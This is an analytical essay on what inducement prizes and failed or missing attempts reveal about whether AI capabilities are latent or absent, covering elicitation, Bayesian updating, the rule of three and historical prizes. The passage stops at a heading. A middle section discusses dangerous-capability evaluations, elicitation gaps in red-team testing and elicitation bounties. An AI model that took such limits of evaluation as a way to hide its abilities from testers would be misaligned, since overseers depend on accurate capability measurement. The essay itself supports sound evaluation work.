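# What the history of inducement prizes reveals about unattempted AI capability milestones

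## Inducement prizes and capabilities nobody has attempted

A task that artificial intelligence (AI) has not done may be one that capable people worked hard on without success, or one that nobody has seriously tried. An unattempted milestone is a stated capability that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has pursued with serious effort. Existing systems might be able to reach it with some work, or they might lack something they need.

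An inducement prize is a reward announced in advance for the first or best achievement of a specified goal. These prizes are useful evidence because they show what happened after someone named a goal and gave people a reason to try. AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, compiled a dataset of inducement prizes going back to the British government's Longitude Prize of 1714. It included only well-specified goals that a sponsor had announced, with a stated sum, before anyone achieved them. For each goal, we therefore know a date when it was still open and what would count as reaching it. Recognition prizes, such as the Nobel Prize or the Fields Medal, reward work already done, so their lists of winners leave out goals that people failed to reach or never tried.

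Grants also differ from prizes in that the funder chooses the recipients and pays them whether or not they succeed. A prize sponsor pays whoever delivers the result, and entrants who fail bear their own costs. A prize can therefore attract people the sponsor has never heard of, though it may attract no one. If a prize is still unclaimed when a researcher collects the data, statisticians call it a censored observation, meaning the researcher knows only that the wait for a winner is longer than the time the prize has been open.

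In AI, the nearest thing to a standing prize is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The reward is reputation, since a lab with the top score can advertise it to customers and recruits. Most benchmarks have no winning score. They stop being useful when they saturate, meaning that the best systems all score so high that the results no longer separate them. Labs can earn this kind of reputation only on tasks that someone has built a test for, and people tend to build tests for tasks that are easy to score. A lab that mastered a task with no benchmark would gain little reputation from it.

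### Latent and absent capabilities

A capability is latent if people could demonstrate it using existing models or methods and a stated amount of effort, but no one has yet done so. It is absent if that much effort would not be enough, because the capability needs new science, much more computing power or a better model. The same capability can therefore be absent when the effort allowed is one afternoon and latent when it is one year.

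One can think of each task as having a smallest sufficient budget, *b*. The capability is latent at any budget of at least *b* and absent at any smaller one. A success on a budget of *e* shows that *b* is at most *e*. A failure on the same budget suggests that *b* is greater than *e*, though bad luck or clumsy work could also explain it. Bayes's rule gives the size of the update from a failure. If nobody has attempted the task, there is no direct evidence about *b*.

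Budgets of effort in AI come in fairly distinct rungs, and telephone banking, a task from a series of surveys that AI Impacts ran among AI researchers, shows how the answer changes from one to the next. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the task as serving callers as well as human operators do, without annoying them more, and including one-off requests such as a replacement card or help with a page of the bank's website. Suppose a bank starts with a general-purpose chatbot:

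1. A better prompt. Asked cold, the chatbot gives generic advice. Once an employee pastes in the bank's rules and a few model conversations, it explains the website correctly. It still cannot replace a card, because it has no access to the bank's systems.
2. A better harness, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. With speech input, a view of the customer's record and permission to place orders, the same model replaces the card. A tester who had stopped at the prompt would have reported that AI could not.
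3. Further training of an existing model. Callers may still find the system irritating: it pauses too long, or talks over them. Training on recordings of good calls might cure that, and no amount of prompting might.
4. A year's work by a well-funded lab. The rare and odd requests remain, and for these a lab might build a new speech model and stage many thousands of difficult calls.
5. New science. If callers with unusual problems still fare worse after all that, and no one can say what further data or engineering would help, the capability is absent at every lower rung.

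A flat statement that AI cannot do telephone banking leaves out the rung, and with it most of the information.

Work on the lower three rungs is called elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools, computing time or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it can do with more skilled or longer effort. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) sketched how such losses could compound in software repair. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source programs, they estimated the fraction of performance that would survive each of several handicaps, including 0.90 for weaker reasoning settings, 0.69 for missing tools and 0.53 for a poorer harness. Multiplied together, all their factors leave about 0.12 of the original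 capability.

That figure is too rough to measure the elicitation gap. The calculation treats the handicaps as independent, when in practice one can make up for another, and several of the factors also include a switch to a weaker model. But a tester who is slightly careless about everything can still miss a great deal, because small losses compound. Nine losses of 5% each would leave 63% of the capability, and nine of 10% would leave 39%.

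### Feasibility in the AI Impacts surveys

The survey series that includes the banking task is unusual because experts answered questions about the fourth rung directly. Respondents read that a task counts as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than ..." should the lab choose to, and that they should "ignore the question of whether they would choose to." This is very nearly the definition of a latent capability, with the budget set at one year of a leading lab's time. It also excludes motive, so it suits milestones that nobody is pursuing.

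The budget in that definition changes over time. A leading lab could use far more computing power in a year in 2023 than in 2016, when the survey series began, so a task could become feasible in the survey's sense without any new idea, just because the labs had grown. The task descriptions matter as much as the budget. One item in the 2023 survey was to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". A proof guided by a mathematician would not qualify, however much of the work the AI had done. Prize sponsors have to settle similar questions when they write their rules.

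*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. They gave 20 of 32 milestones at least even odds of being feasible within ten years, and expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026 and a bestselling book by 2049. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and a longer list of 39 tasks, of which all but six had at least even odds within ten years. The preprint of the later survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the forecast waits for those six: 12 years each for working out the equations that govern a virtual world and for replicating a machine-learning paper, 17 for wiring a house, 19 for researching and writing a machine-learning paper, 22 for proving theorems fit for top journals, and 27 for solving the long-unsolved mathematical problem. AI has since advanced in mathematics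 far faster than the respondents forecast.

Such forecasts are hard to check. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 answers in February 2023 and judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, compared with the roughly 9 that respondents had expected by then. The Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, was 0.21, where 0 is perfect and constant guesses of 50% would score 0.25. But Levermore could count only what had publicly happened, and pointed out that a task can be feasible without anyone having done it. The scoring therefore counted any milestone that a lab could have reached but did not attempt as unmet.

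Some of the 22 milestones that were apparently missed may have gone unmet because no leading lab seriously tried. One was to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, a game of knocking down block towers with a catapult. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that this would be feasible within four years and a 90% chance within six. There was an academic contest for Angry Birds programs, but a leading lab would probably have gained little from spending a year on the game. Another milestone was to defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. The champion Lee Sedol had played about 50,000, while DeepMind's program AlphaGo trained on perhaps a hundred million. A program can easily generate more practice games by playing against itself, so a lab that only wanted to win had no reason to accept the limit. Levermore's count cannot show whether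 labs were unable to do these two tasks or just weren't interested in them.

As Levermore noted, forecasts of what will have happened would be easier to score than forecasts of what will be feasible, but a survey that asked only about what will have happened would lose the information about unattempted tasks. Forecast dates can also change a lot between surveys. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*, and the even-odds date for an AI-written bestselling novel was 2034, compared with 2059 in their figures for the 2016 survey. They suggest that the change may reflect advances in language processing based on the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

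Respondents may also find it hard to separate feasibility from actual use. In the 2023 survey, the even-odds date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation. The two questions describe nearly the same event, and both specified feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they suggest that some respondents may have taken the occupations question to be about adoption anyway. The survey's definition of feasibility is the right one for unattempted milestones, but the answers may mix judgments about what labs could do with guesses about what they will do.

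### Why a milestone goes unattempted

The reason nobody has attempted a capability is also informative. It may be that nobody wants the result, that people believe it is impossible, or that it is forbidden or dangerous.

When nobody wants a result, such as a Go system trained on only 50,000 games, the lack of attempts tells us almost nothing about how difficult it is. The best evidence is then how well AI does on similar tasks that people did care about. If it does those easily, existing methods could probably do the ignored task on a modest budget. The possible exception is a task that nobody wants AI to do because a cheap solution already exists, since labs may never have collected the data or built the tools that AI would need.

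A widespread belief that something is impossible is evidence that the capability is absent, because the people who hold it usually know the field. The strength of that evidence depends on what they have looked at and when. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, little more than a year apart, the date by which machines were given an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, which suggests that expert opinion about what is out of reach can become outdated quickly. Published research can also make capabilities seem further out of reach than they are. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and found that the median paper had tested systems well behind the best then available. The gap was about 1.3 times that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two models from the same company a major version apart. Yet they estimate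 that 52.5% of the abstracts presented their conclusions as being about "AI" in general. They did not rerun the tests, so any given negative finding may still hold for newer models. But someone who decides not to try a task because of such an abstract may be relying on results from a weak model with a poor prompt, and the milestone then stays unattempted for longer.

Forbidden and dangerous milestones are the hardest to interpret. Law, company policy and conscience hold back most of the people who could try to have an AI system help design a biological weapon, and anyone who did try would have good reason to keep quiet, so it is uncertain whether anyone has tried. Nor can one assume, as with the Go handicap, that nobody wants the result. The lack of reports should therefore leave an estimate of the capability about where evidence from related abilities had put it. Because wrongly concluding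 that the capability is absent could lead to deaths, people have looked for evidence by other means.

The main one is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example through hacking or biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions*, recommends capability evaluations as one of several layers of risk management. Evaluators generally use safer tasks as stand-ins for the harm itself. For hacking, they can use capture-the-flag contests, in which solving a security puzzle reveals a hidden string. For biology, they might set written questions about laboratory work.

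The rungs of effort apply to these tests too, and the relevant budget is an attacker's. In its guidance, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes tests of a model's best-case performance, which call for elicitation, from tests of its performance in expected real-world use. It asks evaluators to report what elicitation they carried out. A finding of "not capable" without such a report omits how much effort went into elicitation, as did the flat statement about telephone banking.

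When a lab posts a poor score on an ordinary benchmark, its rivals have an incentive to do better within weeks, but few people are in a position to overturn a finding that a model cannot help with a dangerous task. Outsiders may lack the access or permission to try, and a developer that wants to release the model has no commercial reason to want a higher score. One proposed remedy is the elicitation bounty, an inducement prize for uncovering a model's hidden abilities. It rewards whoever gets the highest performance from an AI system on a chosen task.

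## How to reason from no attempt, failed attempts and quick success

If thirty good teams have gone after a prize and failed, we learn something about whether the goal is reachable. If nobody entered, we learn much less. A simple model shows how much less. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone tries, that the capability is latent at the budget one team has. Let *E* be the number of teams that have tried, and *r* the rate at which teams find the capability if it is latent. If it is absent, they never find it. The chance that every team fails even though the capability is latent is exp(−*rE*), where exp is the exponential function. Bayes's rule then gives:

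updated chance of latency = *p*·exp(−*rE*) / (*p*·exp(−*rE*) + 1 − *p*)

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) uses the same formula for contestants who do not know whether an innovation is feasible. The formula assumes that everyone knows *r* and that, if a capability is latent, teams succeed or fail independently of one another.

With *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1 per team, a single team would succeed about 9.5% of the time if the capability were latent. After ten teams fail, the chance that the capability is latent falls to about 0.14, and after thirty it falls to about 0.02. With no teams, exp(0) is 1 and the formula returns the prior, 0.30, so the estimate depends entirely on how the prior was chosen. The prior might come from expert judgment, results on similar tasks, or the record of past challenges, such as the share of problems that outsiders have solved on InnoCentive,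 a website where firms post research problems with rewards.

The exception is when people stayed away because they thought the goal was too hard. In Halac and colleagues' model, contestants keep working as long as their belief that the goal is feasible is at least *c*/(*rw*), where *c* is the cost of an attempt, *r* is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the goal is feasible, and *w* is the prize. Suppose an attempt costs $50,000, *r* is 0.1, and teams start with a belief of 0.3. For a $10 million prize, the threshold is 0.05, and teams keep trying until about 21 attempts have failed. For a $2 million prize, the threshold is 0.25, and they stop after two or three failures. For a $1 million prize, the threshold is 0.5, so nobody starts.

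In this example, an unclaimed $1 million prize would therefore be almost no evidence against the capability. But if every team had heard of the $10 million prize and none entered, they presumably thought their chance of success was below 5% or expected the work to cost much more. Where nobody offered a reward, as with the Go handicap, the lack of attempts needs neither explanation.

Contestants may also abandon a goal they could have reached because they are unsure it is feasible, as Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare point out in *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*. If teams quit when their belief that the goal is feasible falls to 0.25, and that belief is well calibrated, they will abandon a latent capability one time in four.

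### When failures count for less

The drop from 0.30 to 0.02 after thirty failures depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, illustrates this because the analysts had to quantify how much evidence each failed search provided. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* how they combined four unsuccessful stretches of searching into a probability map for the French investigators.

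In one of these searches, ships listened for the beacons on the plane's two flight recorders. Stone and colleagues gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of having survived the crash, and the sensors a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon within range. The chance of detecting at least one beacon was 0.92 if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they survived or failed together. The analysts gave more weight to the second case and settled on 0.77, so hearing nothing greatly lowered the probability that the plane was anywhere the ships had covered.

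The wreck was in one of those places. Both beacons had apparently failed, so more ships with the same equipment would have heard nothing either. The analysts doubted that the beacons had worked, so they drew a second map that assumed both had failed. The wreck lay in a high-probability area on that map, and a new search in 2011 found it within a week.

AI teams can share a blind spot in the same way, for example if they all use a harness that lacks a necessary tool. Let *s* be the chance that the shared approach cannot reveal a latent capability. If the capability is latent, the chance that no team succeeds is then *s* + (1 − *s*)·exp(−*rE*), which never falls below *s* however many teams try. With *s* = 0.25 and the earlier values of *p* and *r*, the chance that the capability is latent levels off at about 0.10 as failures accumulate.

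It also matters if the rate *r* is unknown. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts by Pythia, a family of open language models, at 128 problems from a mathematics benchmark. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as in the formula above. Averaged over the problems, it fell far more slowly, in proportion to the number of attempts raised to a fixed negative power (a power law), because a small share of very hard problems stayed unsolved long after the others were solved.

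Someone considering an unattempted milestone does not know which kind of problem it is. Suppose *r* still averages 0.1 but varies between milestones according to an exponential distribution, so that low rates are common and high ones rare. The chance of no success for a latent capability becomes 1/(1 + 0.1*E*). After thirty failures it is 0.25, compared with 0.05 under the fixed rate. If the capability is latent, the failures also lower the rate we should expect for the next team from 0.1 to 0.025, because an attempt would probably have succeeded by then if the rate were high.

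Results on related tasks can help to estimate *r* more precisely. When Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the long-run trend in synthetic data, fitting a distribution to the success rates of all the problems gave about a tenth of the error that extending the average curve did.

Poor effort is the simplest of the three complications. Aircraft and ships searched for almost six days before finding any floating debris from flight 447. Stone and colleagues thought such a long delay so unlikely that they gave a 0.7 chance to the search having been ineffective for some unknown reason. Even the most thoroughly searched spots therefore kept at least 70% of their probability relative to places nobody had searched. For AI, *E* should likewise measure effective effort, since ten testers who each typed a few prompts may contribute much less than one good team.

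Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much the quality of a failed attempt can matter in safety testing. If a testing campaign gets a harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If separate prompts each succeed once in 1,000 tries on an unsafe model and once in 2,000 on a safe one, a tester would need about 4,400 failures in a row to lower the odds by the same amount. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, but the gap is large enough that the quality of attempts can easily matter more than their number.

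The chance of latency, starting from 0.30, comes out as follows under each assumption:

| Failed teams | Known rate, independent teams | Shared blind spot (*s* = 0.25) | Unknown rate (average 0.1) | Poor effort (a fifth of a full attempt each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

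The first column is the most favorable case for concluding that a capability is absent. Real attempts probably suffer from all three problems to some degree, so I would treat thirty known failures as cutting the chance by a factor of two or three, unless there is good reason to think the teams were skilled and tried different things.

### The rule of three

A run of failures also puts an upper bound on the success rate, without using *p*. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *x*, they all fail with probability (1 − *x*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an *x* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This 95% upper bound on the success rate is known as the rule of three.

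*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and gave it for *n* above 30. At *n* = 30 the exact bound is 9.5%, close to the rule's 10%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 trials.

The bound applies to the success rate of further attempts of the same kind, not to the chance that the capability is latent. After thirty teams fail, the upper bound is about 10% per team, roughly the rate the worked example assumed for a latent capability. Thirty failures are also compatible with a capability that one team in fifty would find.

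The upper bound is also not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who adopt it out of caution can make worse decisions when they use it in later calculations. It recommends using an informative prior and the whole range of uncertainty instead.

The rule requires independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability of success, according to the textbook summary in O'Reilly's *Case Summary*. AI developers' test results often do not meet these conditions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares some of the zero or near-zero results developers have published. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In its Gemini report, Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded,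 with more attempts for more complex challenges.

Suppose a model fails all 40 challenges in a test, with 30 attempts at each. Using the 1,200 attempts as *n* gives an upper bound of 0.25%, and using the 40 challenges gives 7.5%. Neither is quite right, because attempts at the same challenge face the same obstacles and the challenges differ in difficulty.

Even with independent trials, a clean record is much better evidence against common events than against rare ones. Kaur considers 520 test prompts that produce no harmful output. This result shifts the odds towards a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of about 14, but towards 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only about 1.3. Kaur finds that a clean record on such rare events barely changes the odds that the model could produce the output under any elicitation at all.

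### Why contests can beat single teams

The model so far treats success as all or nothing, but many contests produce scores, and a sponsor usually cares only about the best one. If team scores are normally distributed, the expected best of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 100 is about 2.5. Suppose a milestone requires a score two standard deviations above the mean. One randomly chosen team has a 2.3% chance of reaching it. The chance that at least one team does is 21% with ten teams and 90% with a hundred. A sponsor who hired only one team would probably conclude that the goal was out of reach. This is also a reason to let many teams compete in AI hacking contests before deciding what an AI model can do.

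The benefit shrinks when the teams resemble each other. If half the variance in scores comes from something all the teams share, such as the same underlying model, the expected best score among 100 teams falls from 2.5 standard deviations above the mean to about 1.8.

Economists who study contests have nevertheless often advised sponsors to keep them small. In Taylor (1995), *Digging for Golden Carrots*, each researcher's effort declines as contestants join, so open entry is not the best design. If ten equally good teams compete for $1 million, each wins $100,000 on average, but with a hundred teams the average falls to $10,000, and a good deal of work is no longer worth doing. Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, found that in a large class of contests the sponsor does best to invite just two suppliers, who develop their innovations and then bid the prizes they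 want. However, effort can rise with the number of contestants when lucky results are common, according to *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*.

*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) combined the two effects in one model, and *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested them with data from TopCoder, a platform for programming competitions. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems and competed in virtual rooms of up to 20 people. Rooms working on the same problems had slightly different numbers of contestants, partly because some people who had signed up did not appear. This variation let the researchers compare rooms across 9,661 small contests on 645 problems while controlling for contestants' skill.

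Each additional competitor lowered the average score in a room by about 5 points, from a typical level of around 280. The winning score barely changed overall, but the effect depended on the type of problem. Each additional competitor lowered the winning score by about 5.5 points on problems that drew on a single area of knowledge, where a standard approach usually existed, and raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined several areas.

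An unattempted milestone is probably more like the second kind, since nobody knows which approach will work. This is some reason to prefer an open contest. But the evidence comes from 75-minute puzzles, and nearly all the rooms had 15 to 20 people, so we can't infer from it what happens when a sponsor goes from one team to a hundred, or when an attempt takes two years.

Because of these incentive effects, the number of registered teams in a failed contest is a poor measure of *E*, and hours worked or money spent would be better. A hundred entrants who each expected to lose may have done less work in total than ten who thought they had a chance. In Halac and colleagues' model, if the first entrant to succeed takes the whole prize and everyone sees the success immediately, the chance that somebody succeeds does not depend on the number of entrants, and a larger group just gives up sooner.

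A winning score can also fall short of what the entrants could have achieved. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2023) studied 57 competitions on Kaggle, a data-science contest platform, with an average of 894 players each. In its fitted model, players were less likely to submit another entry when the leading score was high. A score may therefore go unbeaten because few players still think it is worth trying to beat.

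### How sponsors choose their goals

The share of past prizes that somebody won is an unreliable estimate of *p* for a new milestone, because sponsors choose goals that they think are hard but reachable. They have no reason to pay for something easy, and little reason to advertise a prize that they expect nobody to win. TopCoder is an extreme case, since each problem's designer and an engineer try to solve it within the time limit before any contestant sees it.

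Suppose a field has 100 unattempted tasks, of which 50 are easy, 20 are reachable with hard work and 30 are absent. Sponsors ignore the easy tasks and offer prizes for 16 of the hard ones and, mistakenly, for 4 of the absent ones. Given enough time, teams win 80% of the prizes, and 70% of the tasks are latent (either easy or reachable with hard work). Now suppose that only 10 tasks are easy and 70 are absent, and that sponsors choose the same mixture of 16 and 4. Teams still win 80% of the prizes, but only 30% of the tasks are latent. The win rate is the same in both fields because it mostly measures how well sponsors judge difficulty.

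Leaving out easy tasks therefore makes the win rate too low as an estimate for the whole field, while leaving out hopeless ones makes it too high. Timing adds another distortion, because a sponsor who waits until the technology looks ready will see a shorter delay before the win than one who announces the same goal at a random date. Prizes, like benchmarks, also favor goals that are easy to score.

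A historical win rate is a reasonable starting value of *p* for a milestone that a well-informed sponsor might have chosen. It is a much weaker guide for a capability picked at random from a list or because it would be dangerous, so results on similar tasks deserve more weight in those cases.

### What a quick win shows

A single success can settle whether a capability was achievable, even when thirty failures have left the question open. If a team wins soon after the sponsor announces a prize, and no one made a relevant advance in the meantime, the capability was latent, meaning that the means to achieve it at the team's budget already existed on the day of the announcement.

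The budget has to include the team's earlier work, because a group that wins after six months may have already spent five years building the equipment. If the rules require only one demonstration, a system that works once in a thousand tries can win, so a win under those rules doesn't show that the system is reliable.

A quick win is also evidence about similar tasks. In the version of the model where *r* is unknown and averages 0.1, the expected rate rises to about 0.18 if the first team succeeds, but falls to 0.05 if the first success comes from the thirtieth team. How far this carries over depends on how similar the other tasks are.

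A quick win does not show that the prize caused the achievement. Suppose that, without prizes, goals of a certain kind are achieved at a rate of 0.2 a year, so that about 18% of those still open at the start of a year are achieved by its end. If sponsors announce 50 prizes for such goals and the prizes have no effect, teams will still win about nine in the first year, and those nine will look like successes for the sponsors. Finding out whether prizes speed up progress would require comparing goals that had prizes with similar goals that did not, or measuring how much effort people were making before and after the announcement.

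The cause of a quick win affects what we can infer about other unattempted milestones, but not whether the capability was latent. If the winners began work because of the prize, the goal had lacked only an attempt, and the same may be true of other neglected goals. If they had already been working on it for years, it was never an unattempted milestone, and the quick win is mainly evidence that the sponsor offered the prize late.

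## How long famous prizes took to be won, and why

If a quick win shows that a capability was latent, it helps to know how long winning usually takes. AI Impacts spent 10 to 12 hours searching for prizes and published what it found in August 2022, with a warning that the list was incomplete:

| Prize | Goal | Years listed | Value (millions of 2022 dollars) | Outcome by August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
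| Longitude Prize | Finding longitude at sea | 1714–1735 | 5.72 | Awarded |
| Daily Mail prizes | Various flights | 1906–1930 | 0.015–1.5 | Other |
| Orteig Prize | Nonstop flight between New York and Paris | 1919–1927 | 0.44 | Awarded |
| Kremer Prize | Human-powered flight around a figure eight | 1959–1977 | 0.52 | Awarded |
| Six XPRIZE competitions | Various | 1996–2025 | 5–100 | 1 awarded, 5 open |
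| Seven Millennium Problems | Mathematical proofs | 2000–2010 | 1.00 each | 1 awarded, 6 open |
| DARPA Grand Challenge | Driverless race across a desert | 2004–2005 | 3.10 | Awarded |
| NASA Green Flight Challenge | Fuel-efficient flight | 2009–2011 | 1.80 | Awarded |

Excluding the Daily Mail prizes, which have no single outcome, there are 18 prizes. Seven had been won, after 1, 2, 8, 8, 10, 18 and 21 years (a median of 8), and the other 11 were still open.

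That median understates how long a typical prize takes, because it leaves out prizes that nobody had won by August 2022. A prize announced in 2018 counts only if someone won it within about four years. The six open Millennium Problems had gone 22 years without an award, longer than any of the seven waits used to calculate the median.

The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way of handling censored observations, also uses the open prizes. For each age at which a prize was won, it calculates what fraction of the prizes still open at that age stayed open. At 18 years, for example, eight were still open (the Kremer and longitude prizes and the six unsolved Millennium Problems). The Kremer prize was then won, so the fraction is 7/8. Multiplying the fractions up to a given age gives the estimated share of prizes still unclaimed after that many years. If the five open XPRIZE competitions had all been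 running for less than eight years, that share is about 55% after 18 years and just under half after 21, which makes the median wait 21 years rather than 8.

This estimate is fragile as well, because it depends on the outcomes of those five competitions. XPRIZE, the foundation that runs them, planned its $100 million Carbon Removal contest to last four years, and in April 2025 it paid the $50 million top prize to Mati Carbon, a company that spreads crushed rock on farmland. If the other four also paid out within eight years, half of the 18 prizes had winners by the eighth year and the median falls to about nine years. But XPRIZE's timetable mostly determined the four-year wait for Carbon Removal, and when a sponsor pays the best entrant on a fixed date, the wait is weak evidence of how hard the task was.

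The list also omits prizes that ended without a winner, including two well-known XPRIZE competitions that had done so by 2018. In HuffPost's *Outpaced by Innovation* (2013), XPRIZE founder Peter Diamandis wrote that the foundation had already awarded four prizes, but the list includes only one of them. Seven wins out of 18 is therefore not a success rate for prizes in general, or even for XPRIZE.

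### Deciding when somebody won

The start and end dates are also open to argument. In July 1714 the British Parliament offered £10,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea to within one degree, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree. AI Impacts lists John Harrison, a clockmaker, as the winner in 1735, the year he finished his first sea clock. But the watch that met the strictest standard did not make its trial voyage to Jamaica until 1761, and Khan (2015) writes in *Inventing Prizes* that nobody officially won. The board that ran the prize put many obstacles in Harrison's way, and some of its members hoped to win it themselves. Khan counts 47 years before he received compensation from anyone other than the board.

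If we count longitude as a wait of 47 years, the median wait for the seven prizes won is still 8 years, because longitude was already the longest. But the Kaplan–Meier median rises from 21 years to beyond 22, where the 2022 data end. The start date is just as uncertain. Khan notes that people had worked on the problem for more than a century before 1714, and that Spain, Venice and Holland had offered large sums and eventually given up.

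Harrison needed a clock that kept good time on a rolling ship through changes of temperature, and in 1714 no such clock existed. To find longitude within half a degree, which the Earth turns through in two minutes, the clock had to gain or lose less than three seconds a day on a six-week voyage. Harrison spent decades achieving this, so the capability was absent at any ordinary level of effort when Parliament made its offer. One could call it latent given a gifted clockmaker's working life, but nobody could have known that in advance.

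Sponsors can also take years to pay for something people have already done, or never pay at all. Napoleon offered a million francs in 1810 for a machine to spin flax, and Khan reports that Philippe de Girard built one and never received the money. In May 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Problems. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of one, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002 and 2003. The institute awarded him the prize in 2010, and he turned it down. AI Impacts counts ten years from offer to award, but Perelman had posted the full proof within four years of the offer.

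*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). That makes the wait about 26 years from when the Clay Institute offered its prize. But the institute won't consider a solution until two years after publication, so a list based on payments would still show the problem as open.

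The date of the proof is the right one to use for a question about capability, but we still can't infer from it when the proof first became possible to find. Mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis for 167 years, which is good evidence that proving it was very hard for people without an AI system like Claude. It is much weaker evidence about people who had such a system, because they had only had it for a short time. It is unclear how long such a system had been able to find the proof before somebody used it to do so.

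### Feynman's two challenges

In December 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman ended a talk to the American Physical Society by offering two $1,000 prizes. One was for an electric motor that would fit in a cube 1/64 of an inch on each side. The other was for shrinking a page of a book to 1/25,000 of its length and width, so that it could be read with an electron microscope. *Feynman's incentive prizes* (Pease, 2011) quotes his forecast that neither would "have to wait very long for claimants." Because the sponsor, date, reward and audience were the same for both prizes, any difference in how long they took to be won should come mainly from the tasks.

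Inventors soon began arriving at Feynman's laboratory with motors that were too big. In November 1960 William McLellan, an engineer in Pasadena, brought one that was small enough. It had 13 parts and weighed 250 micrograms. According to Engineering & Science, the magazine of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), McLellan built it over two and a half months of lunch hours with a microscope, a watchmaker's lathe and a toothpick. Everything needed to build it was available on the day of the talk except someone with the skill and patience to do it. Feynman told McLellan that he had never formally set up the prize. McLellan had wanted the challenge more than the money, but Feynman felt guilty and sent him a check anyway.

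Nobody claimed the other $1,000 until 1985, when Tom Newman, a graduate student at Stanford, used a beam of electrons to write the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities* in a square 5.9 micrometers wide. According to *Tiny Tale Gets Grand* (Engineering & Science, 1986), Newman already had the basic tools and made a good start over a weekend, then needed about a month of hard work to make the text legible. The electron-beam machine came from US Army-funded research on making computer chips.

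The motor was latent in 1959, and the page was probably latent too for part of the next 26 years. Researchers in Germany were using an electron beam for fine writing within months of the talk. Feynman's letter to Newman also acknowledged that others had apparently made marks as small or smaller, "but no one tried to print an entire page." A laboratory in 1960 lacked equipment that could place a whole page's worth of dots in the right positions. Newman's computer-controlled machine drew a grid of 512 by 512, about 262,000 dots. Other laboratories probably had equipment that could have done the job by some time in the 1970s. If so, the capability was absent at first and then latent for perhaps ten years or more, when nobody bothered to use it.

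Newman came to the prize by luck. Ken Polasko, another student in his research group, read Feynman's talk and suggested trying for it (Kornei, 2016, *The Beginning of Nanotechnology at the 1959 APS Meeting*). Newman's adviser, Fabian Pease, had known about the talk since 1966, but he had encouraged Newman to finish his thesis and avoid side projects. Newman made his first attempt during two days when Pease was away at a conference. Inflation had also cut the value of the $1,000 prize by almost three-quarters by 1985, and few people with access to an electron-beam machine would have changed their plans to win it.

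By 1984, one graduate student could have shrunk a page that far in about a month, although the prize had been open for 24 years without a winner. The long wait was weak evidence that the task was hard, because people had not been trying for all of that time. An equally long wait for the motor would have been much stronger evidence, because the tools were cheap and many people made an attempt.

### The Kremer prize

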